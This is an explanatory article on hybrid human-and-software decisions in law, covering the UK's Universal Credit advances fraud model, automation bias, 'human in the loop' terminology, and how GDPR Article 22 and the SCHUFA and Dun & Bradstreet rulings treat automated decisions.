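# Hybrid human and algorithmic decisions in law: why people stay in the loop and what the law asks of them

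## What is a hybrid decision?

A hybrid decision is a decision about a person to which both software and a human contribute. Lawyers also call it semi-automated. In a bank, a program scores a loan application and a clerk grants or refuses the loan. On a social network, a classifier flags a post and a moderator removes it or leaves it up. Employers, border forces, courts and health insurers make decisions in similar ways. *HYDE*, a legal research project at Umeå University in Sweden, focuses on hybrid decisions in policing, welfare and online moderation, where they affect people's fundamental rights.

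The software can be quite simple. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic alongside machine learning. The human contribution varies far more, from a full inquiry into the case to a glance at a screen, and a good deal of law depends on the difference. European and British data protection law, for instance, restricts or requires safeguards for decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part.

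### One request, from form to appeal

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance of up to its estimated amount. In the financial year 2024–25, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion in total. DWP staff once verified every claimant's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. Today a machine-learning model sorts the requests first, and DWP describes most of the steps in its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

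The process starts when Universal Credit's computers pass the details of a live claim to the model, which developers trained on the characteristics of earlier claims and the outcomes of earlier advances. People have already influenced the result by this point, though none of them is reviewing the case. The claimant filled in the form, the developers chose which characteristics the model uses, and caseworkers' past findings of fraud presumably make up part of the training data.

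The model uses the claim data to compute a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent. The referral follows in real time and the employee who handles the case never sees the score, so people influence the score by building and retraining the model. In some other systems, a person could correct the score or the data behind it before anything else happened.

A probability has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the department treats a request as high-risk. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score and DWP staff review those who score above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, a request that scored 0.81 would go to a caseworker and one that scored 0.79 would not. This figure is invented, since DWP withholds the model's technical details under the Freedom of Information Act. Whoever sets the threshold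 decides for all claimants at once. Lowering it puts more honest claimants through a check, while raising it lets more fraud through unreviewed.

When an application scores above the threshold, a DWP employee examines the available information and approves or declines the advance without knowing that the model produced the referral. DWP also mixes a random control group in with the high-risk cases, so a referral is weaker evidence that something is wrong with the application. By contrast, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists among the features of good oversight that users see each output with a confidence score, a statistical measure of how certain the model is. A confidence score is not quite the same as a fraud probability, but DWP's design addresses the concern that reviewers may defer to a number they see, while the checklist addresses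 the concern that without one they have less information for judging the software's output.

How DWP handles requests below the line is less clear. It states that "there is always a human intervention and decision", and that a human makes all payment decisions. Yet in both that record and its fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically", and finds that review adds a median of one day. These statements are consistent only if the promise of a human decision covers flagged requests alone. On that reading, a person decides every refusal, while software alone pays claimants whom neither the model nor any other fraud check has flagged.

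A claimant whom the employee turns down can appeal through the ordinary channels, because DWP has no separate procedure for the model's referrals. The claimant can also ask again, and the refusal does not settle the underlying Universal Credit claim. People later review the system as a whole. DWP's fairness analysis found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers then rejected the two groups' requests at equivalent rates. No caseworker could have spotted the difference in referral rates from a single file. The department decided to retrain the model.

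### How much the human contributes

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An advance that goes out before anyone has opened the file seems to fit this definition.

A person contributes to a hybrid decision, but the contribution can be very small. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) used the name quasi-automation for cases where humans serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. One of Wagner's examples is the border search. Algorithms analyse airline passenger records and social media data to compute the probability that a traveller belongs to a group of criminals. Police officers choose the probability at which they will search someone, and in theory they may ignore the result.

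Wagner argues that officers follow it in practice, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system and partly because officers have little time. Frontex, the EU's border agency, put the average time a guard has to judge a traveller at 12 seconds. That figure covers border checks in general, and Wagner's view that officers pursue every lead is based on conversations with people who know the field, so the example is more useful for explaining the idea than for showing how common the practice is. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Wagner put the human share of such decisions at "three to five seconds where somebody is looking over this".

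Whether a decision is quasi-automated depends on what people do in practice, whatever their job description allows. A caseworker with full authority to reject the software's suggestions can start accepting them routinely when the caseload grows.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most policy documents describe the person's position in relation to a loop. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, named three arrangements in its ethics guidelines. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, people intervene while designing the system and then monitor it as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

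In the Universal Credit case, the caseworker with a flagged file is in the loop, the analysts who study the model's referral statistics are on the loop, and the officials who chose to keep the model running are in command.

Writers do not use the terms consistently. The expert group's wording for the first arrangement requires only that a person be able to step in. Spain's government data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a stricter version, in which the AI makes a suggestion and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens.

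Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "loop" metaphor for decisions of this sort. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because sensor readings travel to the operator and instructions travel back to the motors. A decision about a person normally has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" mostly serves to reassure, as "greenwashing" does, and that it hides important details such as what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether intervening changes anything. The criticism is fair, because someone who learns only that a system has a human in the loop cannot tell whether that human is a careful caseworker or Wagner's rubber stamp.

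### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them causally, by whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is necessary to the decision, or constitutive, and therefore in the loop. Baum and Laux liken this person to a gate. If the process would finish anyway but the person could stop it or change the result, the person is corrective and on the loop, and works like a switch.

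An influential engineering scale of automation illustrates the difference between requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the human does nothing, the computer acts only at the level with the veto. Similarly, in online moderation, a flagged post that no moderator reads stays up if a moderator must confirm each removal, but stays down if removal is automatic and the moderator can only restore it.

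The answer depends on which process one examines. Baum and Laux give the example of a partly self-driving car whose driver may have to confirm every lane change but can only override the route. The benefit advances divide in a similar way. A flagged request cannot go ahead without a caseworker's approval, but DWP's remark about automatic approval appears to mean that an unflagged one can. A department can therefore truthfully say that its system has a human in the loop even if this is so for only some of the people whose requests it handles.

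Corrective involvement also varies in timing. An operator who watches live can stop a decision before it takes effect. An auditor who reads the logs a week later can only improve future decisions, and an official who sets limits in advance shapes what the system may do without seeing any case. DWP's retraining resembles the auditor's work because it may help later claimants but not those the old model has already referred.

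A person in one of these positions is not necessarily an overseer. In the EU's AI Act, human oversight means that people monitor a high-risk system and can interpret, override or stop it. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially.

An employee who must click "approve" before any decision is issued is fully in the loop, even if they approve every case without reading it. But that employee monitors nothing, so wrong outputs get through as easily as right ones. A supervisor whose approval isn't required may protect people better, provided they have the training, information and power to stop the process.

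Baum and Laux offer this as a taxonomy and do not claim to interpret the AI Act's own terms. They accept that one person can hold both roles. For example, a caseworker may decide each file and also watch for signs that the referrals are going wrong. They expect this combination to cause problems because people who help run a process become less detached from it. As a partial remedy, they suggest a separate overseer higher in the organisation.

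### Discretion, accountability and automation bias

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes based on the individual case. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which classed people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the discretion to choose between custody and rehabilitation. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, so they used less discretion than they formally had.

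Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. If an agency withdraws a person's funding on a program's advice, an accountable official must be able to show a court or an auditor what the program advised, what the official did with the advice, and why. The EDPS names audit trails and decision logs as tools for this. A log only preserves the evidence, so someone with power over the official still has to read it.

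Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS recounts, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, both beginners and experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate, even though they could see the image. Automation bias can make a hybrid decision quasi-automated without anyone planning it. The EDPS reasons that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

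Organisations adopt software partly to save money and to treat similar cases alike, and they do both by giving staff less discretion. But accountability, as usually understood, requires a person who could have decided otherwise and can answer for the result.

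## Why do organisations automate decisions and still keep a person involved?

Some decisions are too numerous for any workforce to handle. In February 2020 people were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so watching it all in real time would have required 30,000 people watching at every moment of the day and night. Between January and March of that year YouTube removed over 6.1 million videos for allegedly breaking its rules, and automated flagging had found 5.7 million of them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites the upload and removal figures to show how scale leads organisations to take people out of a process when no law requires their involvement.

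Speed can matter as much as volume. Trading programs buy and sell shares within millionths of a second, and a firm that made an employee approve each trade would lose to its competitors. In government, the pressure comes from policymakers, who have called for more efficiency and digitalisation in policing, welfare and online moderation, according to Umeå University's *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making*.

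Organisations also automate decisions to make them more consistent. Two caseworkers who read the same file may reach different results, and one caseworker may decide it differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon. A scoring model with fixed settings gives the same file the same score. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, quote the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls unwanted variation between judgments "noise" and argues that algorithms can eliminate it.

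Many advocates of automation also distrust human judgment. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, an article on machine learning in government, lists poor memory, fatigue, cognitive bias and racial prejudice among the failings of individuals, and groupthink and free riding among those of organisations. Solove and Matsumi use the name Awful Human Argument for the claim that machines should make decisions because people make them badly. They distinguish it from the Better Together Argument, which holds that software improves human decisions by supplying more information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2016, when it let judges consult a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, because the program gave them "more complete information".

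Taken alone, the Awful Human Argument supports full automation, and the Better Together Argument supports a hybrid decision. But organisations also keep people involved for reasons that have little to do with making better decisions.

### Legal and practical incentives

Enarsson, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi (2022), in *Approaching the Human in the Loop*, argue that legal and practical incentives together produce hybrid systems. An organisation brings in software to handle its cases, then keeps people in the process to preserve human agency and accountability, provide legal safeguards or control quality. The article examines these incentives in policing, social welfare and online moderation. On this account, an organisation can end up with a hybrid system even if nobody involved would have chosen one for its own sake.

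Crootof and colleagues collected American examples from the same fields, which show how differently the law can affect the choice. In policing, a Colorado statute requires government agencies that use facial recognition in decisions with legal effects to provide "meaningful human review" by trained people with the authority to alter the decision. In welfare, the pressure may come from a lawsuit, as when Michigan promised to involve a person in every finding of unemployment fraud after claimants brought a class action against its automated system. For online moderation, US law generally protects platforms from liability when they take down lawful posts and does not require them to have a person look first, so platforms keep moderators mainly for practical reasons, such as people's better grasp of context.

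Older laws can also require human involvement by accident. Only certain professionals may write a prescription, so a program that recommends a drug needs a human prescriber, even though the legislators never considered software. In *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, written for the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) also traces hybrid arrangements to legal demands for human intervention. *Digitalised Government in the Anthropocene* (2025) maps how both legal rules and norms outside the law influence the way authorities introduce semi-automated and fully automated systems.

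Another practical reason to keep a person involved is to get people to accept the system. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human oversight made people more willing to use automated advice, though it may have made the results less accurate. An organisation that has paid for software might therefore want a human overseer just to get staff or customers to use it.

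### Nine roles for a person

The labels "quality control" and "accountability" can cover very different jobs. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Correcting the result | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them on religious grounds. |
| Stopping a failing system | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive. |
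| Giving reasons | A manager explains a dismissal so that the employee can decide whether to contest it. |
| Protecting dignity | A judge passes sentence even though a program might predict reoffending more accurately. |
| Carrying liability | A doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis answers for the harm. |
| Standing in | An employee's signature serves as proof that the organisation did something about the risks of automation. |
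| Slowing things down | A trader has to approve each high-speed share trade. |
| Keeping a job | A driver stays employed in the cab of a self-driving truck. |
| Acting as an interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into a program and explains the result. |

Crootof and colleagues include both admirable and distasteful reasons for keeping a person involved, and they note that one person often fills several roles at once. They also divide correction into three tasks: fixing a plain factual error, adapting a generally sound result to unusual circumstances, and counteracting a bias that the software learned from its data.

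The Michigan case shows what can happen without anyone to correct errors. The state's system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. If no answer came, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No person took part at any stage. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. Review seems to have helped, although the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest.

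One reason to keep a person involved is to protect dignity, which is harder to measure than error. One view, influential in Europe, is that letting a program settle an important matter reduces the person affected to a data record. In the strong version of this view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as taking account of context or giving the person a chance to object. A reviewer who merely confirms the software's output might therefore have some value under the strong version, but has none under the weaker one.

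Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, finds a similar division among legal scholars. Some give instrumental reasons for human control, such as the need for someone who can be held liable. Others treat the human element as indispensable in itself but, Koulu observes, rarely explain why at any length. The philosopher John Danaher does offer an explanation. He holds that a legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. Huq complains in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction has precisely defined such a right.

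### The wrong person for the role

Someone who is good at one of these roles may be useless in another. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives genuine reasons for the result must understand how the software reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, does not need the power to change it. A person who is there only to take the blame needs neither that understanding nor that power.

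A clerk at an American motor vehicle office may answer every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk deals with the software on the public's behalf and gives people a convenient target for their anger, but can't correct anything. The clerk's explanation is also useless to someone who wants to know what to challenge.

The Universal Credit caseworker, who reviews flagged requests without seeing the fraud score, has almost the opposite strengths. The caseworker can correct an error and explain why the department refused an advance, but not why the model flagged the claimant. If the law also required an explanation of the flag, the department would have to give the caseworker information it now withholds to keep the review independent.

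Other roles conflict because what benefits one person harms another. A person who slows down share trading may prevent a crash, but the same delay in a benefits office would hurt claimants waiting for money. Keeping drivers in self-driving trucks protects their jobs but could raise shipping costs and lead to more accidents. If a program predicted reoffending better than a judge, a court that kept the judge for the sake of dignity would be accepting some additional errors. Crootof and colleagues think this could be the right choice in sentencing, but they want lawmakers to make it openly.

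People do not always state their real reasons for wanting to keep a person involved. Professionals who fear for their jobs can say that they are needed to catch mistakes, and they may well be right. Doctors and lawyers both emphasise the need for human experts in their own fields. But when people defend jobs by talking about safety, they obscure an alternative. If errors are the real concern, a regulator could demand better software instead, which might protect patients more but save fewer doctors' jobs.

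### Adding a person to escape the rules

Involving a person can also help an organisation avoid certain legal rules. The European rules on solely automated decisions, for example, give companies an incentive to add a human, because decisions with enough human involvement fall outside them. Scholars disagree about how much involvement is enough.

Makers of medical software in the United States can sometimes avoid a slow and expensive approval process by leaving the decision to a health professional. A medical device usually needs approval or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 generally exempts software that supports a professional's decision, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to a life-threatening reaction to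 infection, its team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that the system qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device.

The exemption depends on what the designer intends. Crootof and colleagues note that a process can qualify even if it would work without a human. The Duke case is evidence that developers design around the legal boundary, but it doesn't mean that Duke's clinicians approved the alerts without checking them. A design that keeps the doctor in charge may also be good medicine.

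Keeping a person involved can also help an organisation in court. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that a secret scoring program violated due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because they could not find out how it reached its conclusions. Such a challenge is harder when an official has formally made the decision. Liability law may add to the incentive. If courts blame the doctor who accepted a program's wrong diagnosis, the program's developer has good reason to leave the final decision to a doctor, even one who has no practical way to spot the mistake.

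The law sometimes gives organisations a reason to keep people out of decisions. The US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human oversight of the material it collected, on the theory that no constitutional "search" took place if no person was involved. YouTube reportedly automates copyright removals partly because a human reviewer would be expected to carry out a complex and costly analysis of fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

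These incentives reward a person's presence, whether or not the person achieves anything. Green (2021), who collected more than forty policies requiring human oversight, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that they let agencies adopt faulty software while shirking accountability for it. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu suggests that human oversight is popular because it is easy to introduce and observe, but warns that it may turn into an "empty procedural shell". An inspector can confirm in minutes that a company employs reviewers, but would need much longer to find out whether they protect anyone.

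### Where discretion goes

Most of the admirable roles a person can play in an automated decision depend on discretion, because someone with no room to choose can't correct a result or fit it to the individual case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, social workers and other front-line staff in effect make policy. Legislation can't anticipate every situation, so these staff have to fill the gaps.

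Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers had changed decision-making in large Dutch agencies. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, as they called it, officials still decide, but they follow forms and steps set by the software. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the software issues the decisions, as it did for student grants and traffic fines. The people who design the system and translate legislation into code then make the important choices.

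Suppose a benefit covers "reasonable" rent. A caseworker could accept an unusually high rent for a wheelchair user who needs a ground-floor flat. A system designer who has to set a fixed limit, say £900 a month, decides what is reasonable for every claimant in advance, without meeting any of them. Discretion still exists, but it has moved to someone claimants are unlikely to know about.

Meyer (2024) shows that people make decisions at many stages of developing and deploying such software, starting with whether to build it at all. Human limitations and biases enter at each stage. The shift away from the front line is not universal, however. Naarttijärvi (2019), writing about police technology, argues that opaque tools can widen the discretion that the law leaves to the authorities.

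### Does justice need human judgment?

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) makes the clearest case for leaving discretion with someone who can look at the individual. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A machine-learning model generalises from earlier cases. A hand-written rule also generalises, because its author had to decide beforehand which facts would count.

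More detailed data would not solve the problem. If the rent program ignores disability, its designers can add a field for it, but the next claimant may have a reason that nobody anticipated, such as a violent former partner who lives near all the cheaper flats. However many fields the designers add, the program still treats the claimant as one of a group of people with the same entries. Binns's earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), describes the underlying ideal as treating people as unique individuals.

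People generalise too, which is an obvious objection to Binns's argument. A caseworker with twenty years' experience sees types of claimant, and a busy one may see little else. The argument still holds if it is about what people can do, but a particular caseworker may not do it. An organisation that wants individual justice has to provide the conditions for it.

Solove and Matsumi doubt that a machine's decision is simply a human decision with the mistakes removed. Software gives more weight to what can be counted, so using it changes which considerations matter in a decision. In sentencing, a program can estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that risk should matter against the seriousness of the crime or the prospect of reform, because that depends on what punishment is for. A court that spends its time on whether the estimate is accurate may neglect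 the question of how much weight to give it.

They also question what accuracy means in sentencing. There can be a correct answer about whether a defendant committed a crime, but there is not necessarily a correct length of sentence. The program's prediction of whether someone will reoffend is also unstable, because the sentence itself can change the outcome, for example through education in prison or the company of other inmates.

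The objection that automated systems lose detail is weaker than it was. Solove and Matsumi wrote largely about scoring and ranking systems that need information in countable form, but language models can now read a claimant's letter or a probation report. Someone still has to decide how much weight each consideration deserves and justify that choice to the people affected.

Defenders of automation reply that discretion allows arbitrary decisions as well as merciful ones. The caseworker who accepts the wheelchair user's high rent may refuse the same request from someone less likeable. American legislators passed mandatory sentencing laws to curb judges' biases and make sentences more uniform, although later court decisions gave judges much of their freedom back. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed that the law should sometimes keep people out of the loop where they would introduce error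 and bias.

Solove and Matsumi answer that inconsistency has advantages. If one official in ten is prejudiced, most applicants will meet one of the other nine, but a prejudiced program that handles every application harms everyone in the group it is prejudiced against. This is a good argument against assuming that uniform decisions are fair, but a weaker defence of human decisions, because scattered prejudice is harder to find. DWP detected its model's uneven referral rates, but it would be much harder to find a similar pattern among hundreds of caseworkers who each handle a small number of files.

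Green, whom Solove and Matsumi cite, sees an "inherent tension" in hybrid decisions between the consistency that algorithms offer and the flexibility that people offer. When a reviewer departs from the software's result, the decision may suit the individual better but is less consistent with others. A reviewer who never departs from it adds no flexibility. Solove and Matsumi expect reviewers to feel pressure to agree with the software, since those who disagree will probably have to write a long justification and face suspicion from colleagues.

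### What careful review costs

Individual judgment also takes time, which automation was partly meant to save. Suppose an office receives 100 applications and an employee needs 30 minutes to decide each one. The office then buys software that recommends a result. The figures below are invented and leave out the cost of the software.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| An employee decides all 100 cases, at 30 minutes each | 50 hours | none |
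| An employee confirms all 100 recommendations, at 3 minutes each | 5 hours | 45 hours |
| An employee reviews all 100 recommendations, at 20 minutes each | about 33 hours | about 17 hours |
| An employee reviews only 20 flagged cases, at 20 minutes each | about 7 hours | about 43 hours |

If a decision originally took 30 minutes, a three-minute check saves the office 90 percent of its staff time, a 20-minute review saves a third, and a 30-minute review saves nothing. More than 60 percent of the saving from the three-minute check therefore depends on keeping the review shallow rather than spending 20 minutes on it.

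Staffing then tends to determine how thoroughly each case is reviewed. In a 40-hour week, one employee can confirm 800 recommendations at three minutes each but can review only 120 at 20 minutes each. If managers plan for 800, the employee cannot realistically read the files carefully.

Shallow review can end up saving no time. It takes about 28 fewer hours than the 20-minute review, but if it let through 15 more wrong decisions and each led to a two-hour appeal, the appeals would use up all the time saved. The office loses that time only when people appeal, however, and those who accept a wrong refusal bear the harm themselves.

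Some short reviews are sound. Software that gathers the documents and checks the arithmetic could cut a careful decision from 30 minutes to 15 without any loss of judgment. Little is known about how often organisations save time this way and how often they save it by skimping on the review. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) note the lack of empirical understanding of the real-world conditions that affect hybrid decisions.

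Reviewing only the flagged cases saves nearly as much time as the three-minute check and still allows 20 minutes for each file that a person opens, but the other 80 applicants get no human judgment. Binns identifies this uneven application of human judgment as a source of injustice in its own right. A person considers an applicant's unusual circumstances only if the software flags the file.

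## When does European data protection law treat a decision as fully automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations can sometimes avoid this rule by adding a person to the process. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated means. An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea to other decisions, and Article 22 replaced the directive's rule in May 2018.

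The EU's national data protection regulators, then known jointly as the Article 29 Working Party, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in guidelines they adopted in 2017, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, did the same in 2023. The regulators rejected the reading that the article's "right not to be subject to" such a decision lets a company automate until somebody objects. A company therefore needs a legal ground before it automates a decision of this kind, whether or not anyone complains.

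### What the rule covers

Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It doesn't cover a music service's software choosing the next song without human involvement, because the choice has little effect on the listener.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. Similarly significant effects are harder to define. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. According to Rijo, most targeted advertising has effects too slight to count.

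The word "solely" is the hardest to interpret. People design every system and choose its thresholds, so if that work counted as human involvement, no decision would ever be solely automated. The word therefore makes sense only if human involvement means involvement in the individual case, which still leaves open how much involvement is enough.

### Exceptions and safeguards

An organisation may take a solely automated decision with significant effects only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

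The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. The Working Party read the word narrowly and expected organisations to use a less intrusive method if one would work. But it accepted in its guidelines that an employer with an exceptionally large number of applicants may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with forty applicants would find it much harder to argue this.

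Organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must also offer safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must set out suitable protections.

An organisation that qualifies for an exception can automate the decision first and provide these safeguards afterwards, on request. For example, an online lender that meets the contract exception can let its software refuse a loan, as long as the applicant can then reach a person, give their view and challenge the refusal. In Baum and Laux's terms, this person is a switch and not a gate, because the refusal stands if the applicant never asks for human review.

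### Why "solely" rewards adding a person

An organisation that gives an employee a real part in the decision before it takes effect needs no exception and owes the person affected none of the three safeguards. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duties to process data fairly and keep it accurate, but they do not guarantee the person a new review of the decision.

Article 22's protections therefore end abruptly once there is enough human involvement. Suppose two banks refuse similar applicants. One uses software alone under the contract exception, so its applicant can demand a human review and contest the result. At the other, a clerk spends ten minutes on the file, just enough to count as human involvement, and makes a poor decision. The second applicant has fewer rights under Article 22 despite having had more human attention.

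Under the Working Party's guidelines, human involvement has to be meaningful, and an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating it. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision remains solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, endorsed the guidelines in 2018.

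On this reading, Wagner's quasi-automated decisions legally count as solely automated. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they are hard for outsiders to enforce. A rejected applicant may receive a letter with an employee's name on it but no evidence of what the employee did. The organisation holds that evidence, such as the time spent on each file and the share of recommendations rejected, and a regulator or judge has to ask for it.

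### When the score is the decision

An earlier automated step may still fall under Article 22 even if a person thoroughly reviews the case at the end. The Court of Justice reached this conclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating the probability that she would repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that only its customers, the lenders, made decisions.

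The applicant could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said that it decided nothing, and the bank made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read the word "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have left a gap in legal protection. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low, so the score in effect settled the outcome before any bank employee looked at the application.

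The judgment changes what a lender gains by adding a clerk:

| How the loan is refused | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| The bank's software refuses and nobody reads the file | The refusal is solely automated |
| A clerk confirms every refusal without looking into it | The refusal is still solely automated, on the regulators' reading |
| A clerk weighs the applicant's circumstances and often departs from the software's recommendation | Article 22 does not apply |
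| A clerk signs the refusal but draws strongly on a credit agency's score | The agency's score is a solely automated decision |

A credit agency in the last position needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German judge to decide whether a national scoring statute provided the necessary legal authority.

The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 99 in 100 low-scoring applicants clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 and examines income and savings in every case may not. The agency's legal position also depends on how lenders use its scores, so the same score could be an automated decision when it goes to one bank and only information when it goes to another. An agency that wants to be safe has to find out how each lender uses its scores or treat every score as an automated decision.

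### What explanation is owed

Someone who wants to contest an automated decision needs to know roughly how it was made. Separate articles of the GDPR require organisations to disclose that they make solely automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what these articles require in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness (C-203/22).

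A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach it, and that a general description of how credit scoring works was not enough.

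The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court said that a company does not meet the duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, since most people could not use either. It suggested that a company might instead show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Suppose a consumer needs 600 points and has 580, and a late payment three years ago cost 35. The company could explain that the consumer would have passed with 615 points without the late payment. A consumer who had paid on time would then know to challenge the record of that payment.

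Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this objection must submit the information it claims is protected to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically exclude the right to an explanation when a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

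SCHUFA brings the credit agency within Article 22, and Dun & Bradstreet determines what the agency must then explain. The GDPR ties the duty to disclose the logic to solely automated decisions, requiring the information "at least in those cases". How much someone can demand to know about a hybrid decision is less certain, which gives a company with secrets to protect another reason to involve a human in the decision.

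### Decisions made in several stages

Article 22 is easiest to apply to a process with one decision at the end. Many organisations instead sort people into groups with software, treat each group differently, and involve staff at only some stages. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined how Article 22 applies to such processes. The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 resolved only some of the problems they found.

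An organisation may provide adequate human involvement in some decisions but not in others. An employer with 1,000 applicants might, for example, use software to reject 800, then have a recruiter carefully read the other 200 applications and invite ten people to an interview. The employer could truthfully say that a person chose everyone it invited, even though no person considered the 800 rejections. Because Article 22 gives a right to each individual, it seems more faithful to the rule to ask whether a person was involved in the decision about each applicant than whether a person was involved in the recruitment process as a whole.

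It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. If the employer's software only ranks the 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter reads from the top and stops after 200, the software has rejected nobody and the recruiter has not considered the person in 900th place. Under SCHUFA, a court could treat the ranking as the decision if the recruiter draws strongly on it. But that judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another, and a ranking inside a single employer's system might raise different questions.

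Binns and Veale also ask whether significance depends on a decision's possible effects or its actual ones. Suppose an EU agency copied the British model for Universal Credit advances, which refers some requests to a caseworker but never refuses anyone itself. If only actual effects count, the automated step might never be significant enough for Article 22, even though it determines who faces a risk of refusal. If possible effects count, Article 22 might cover the step for everyone, including the people the step helps.

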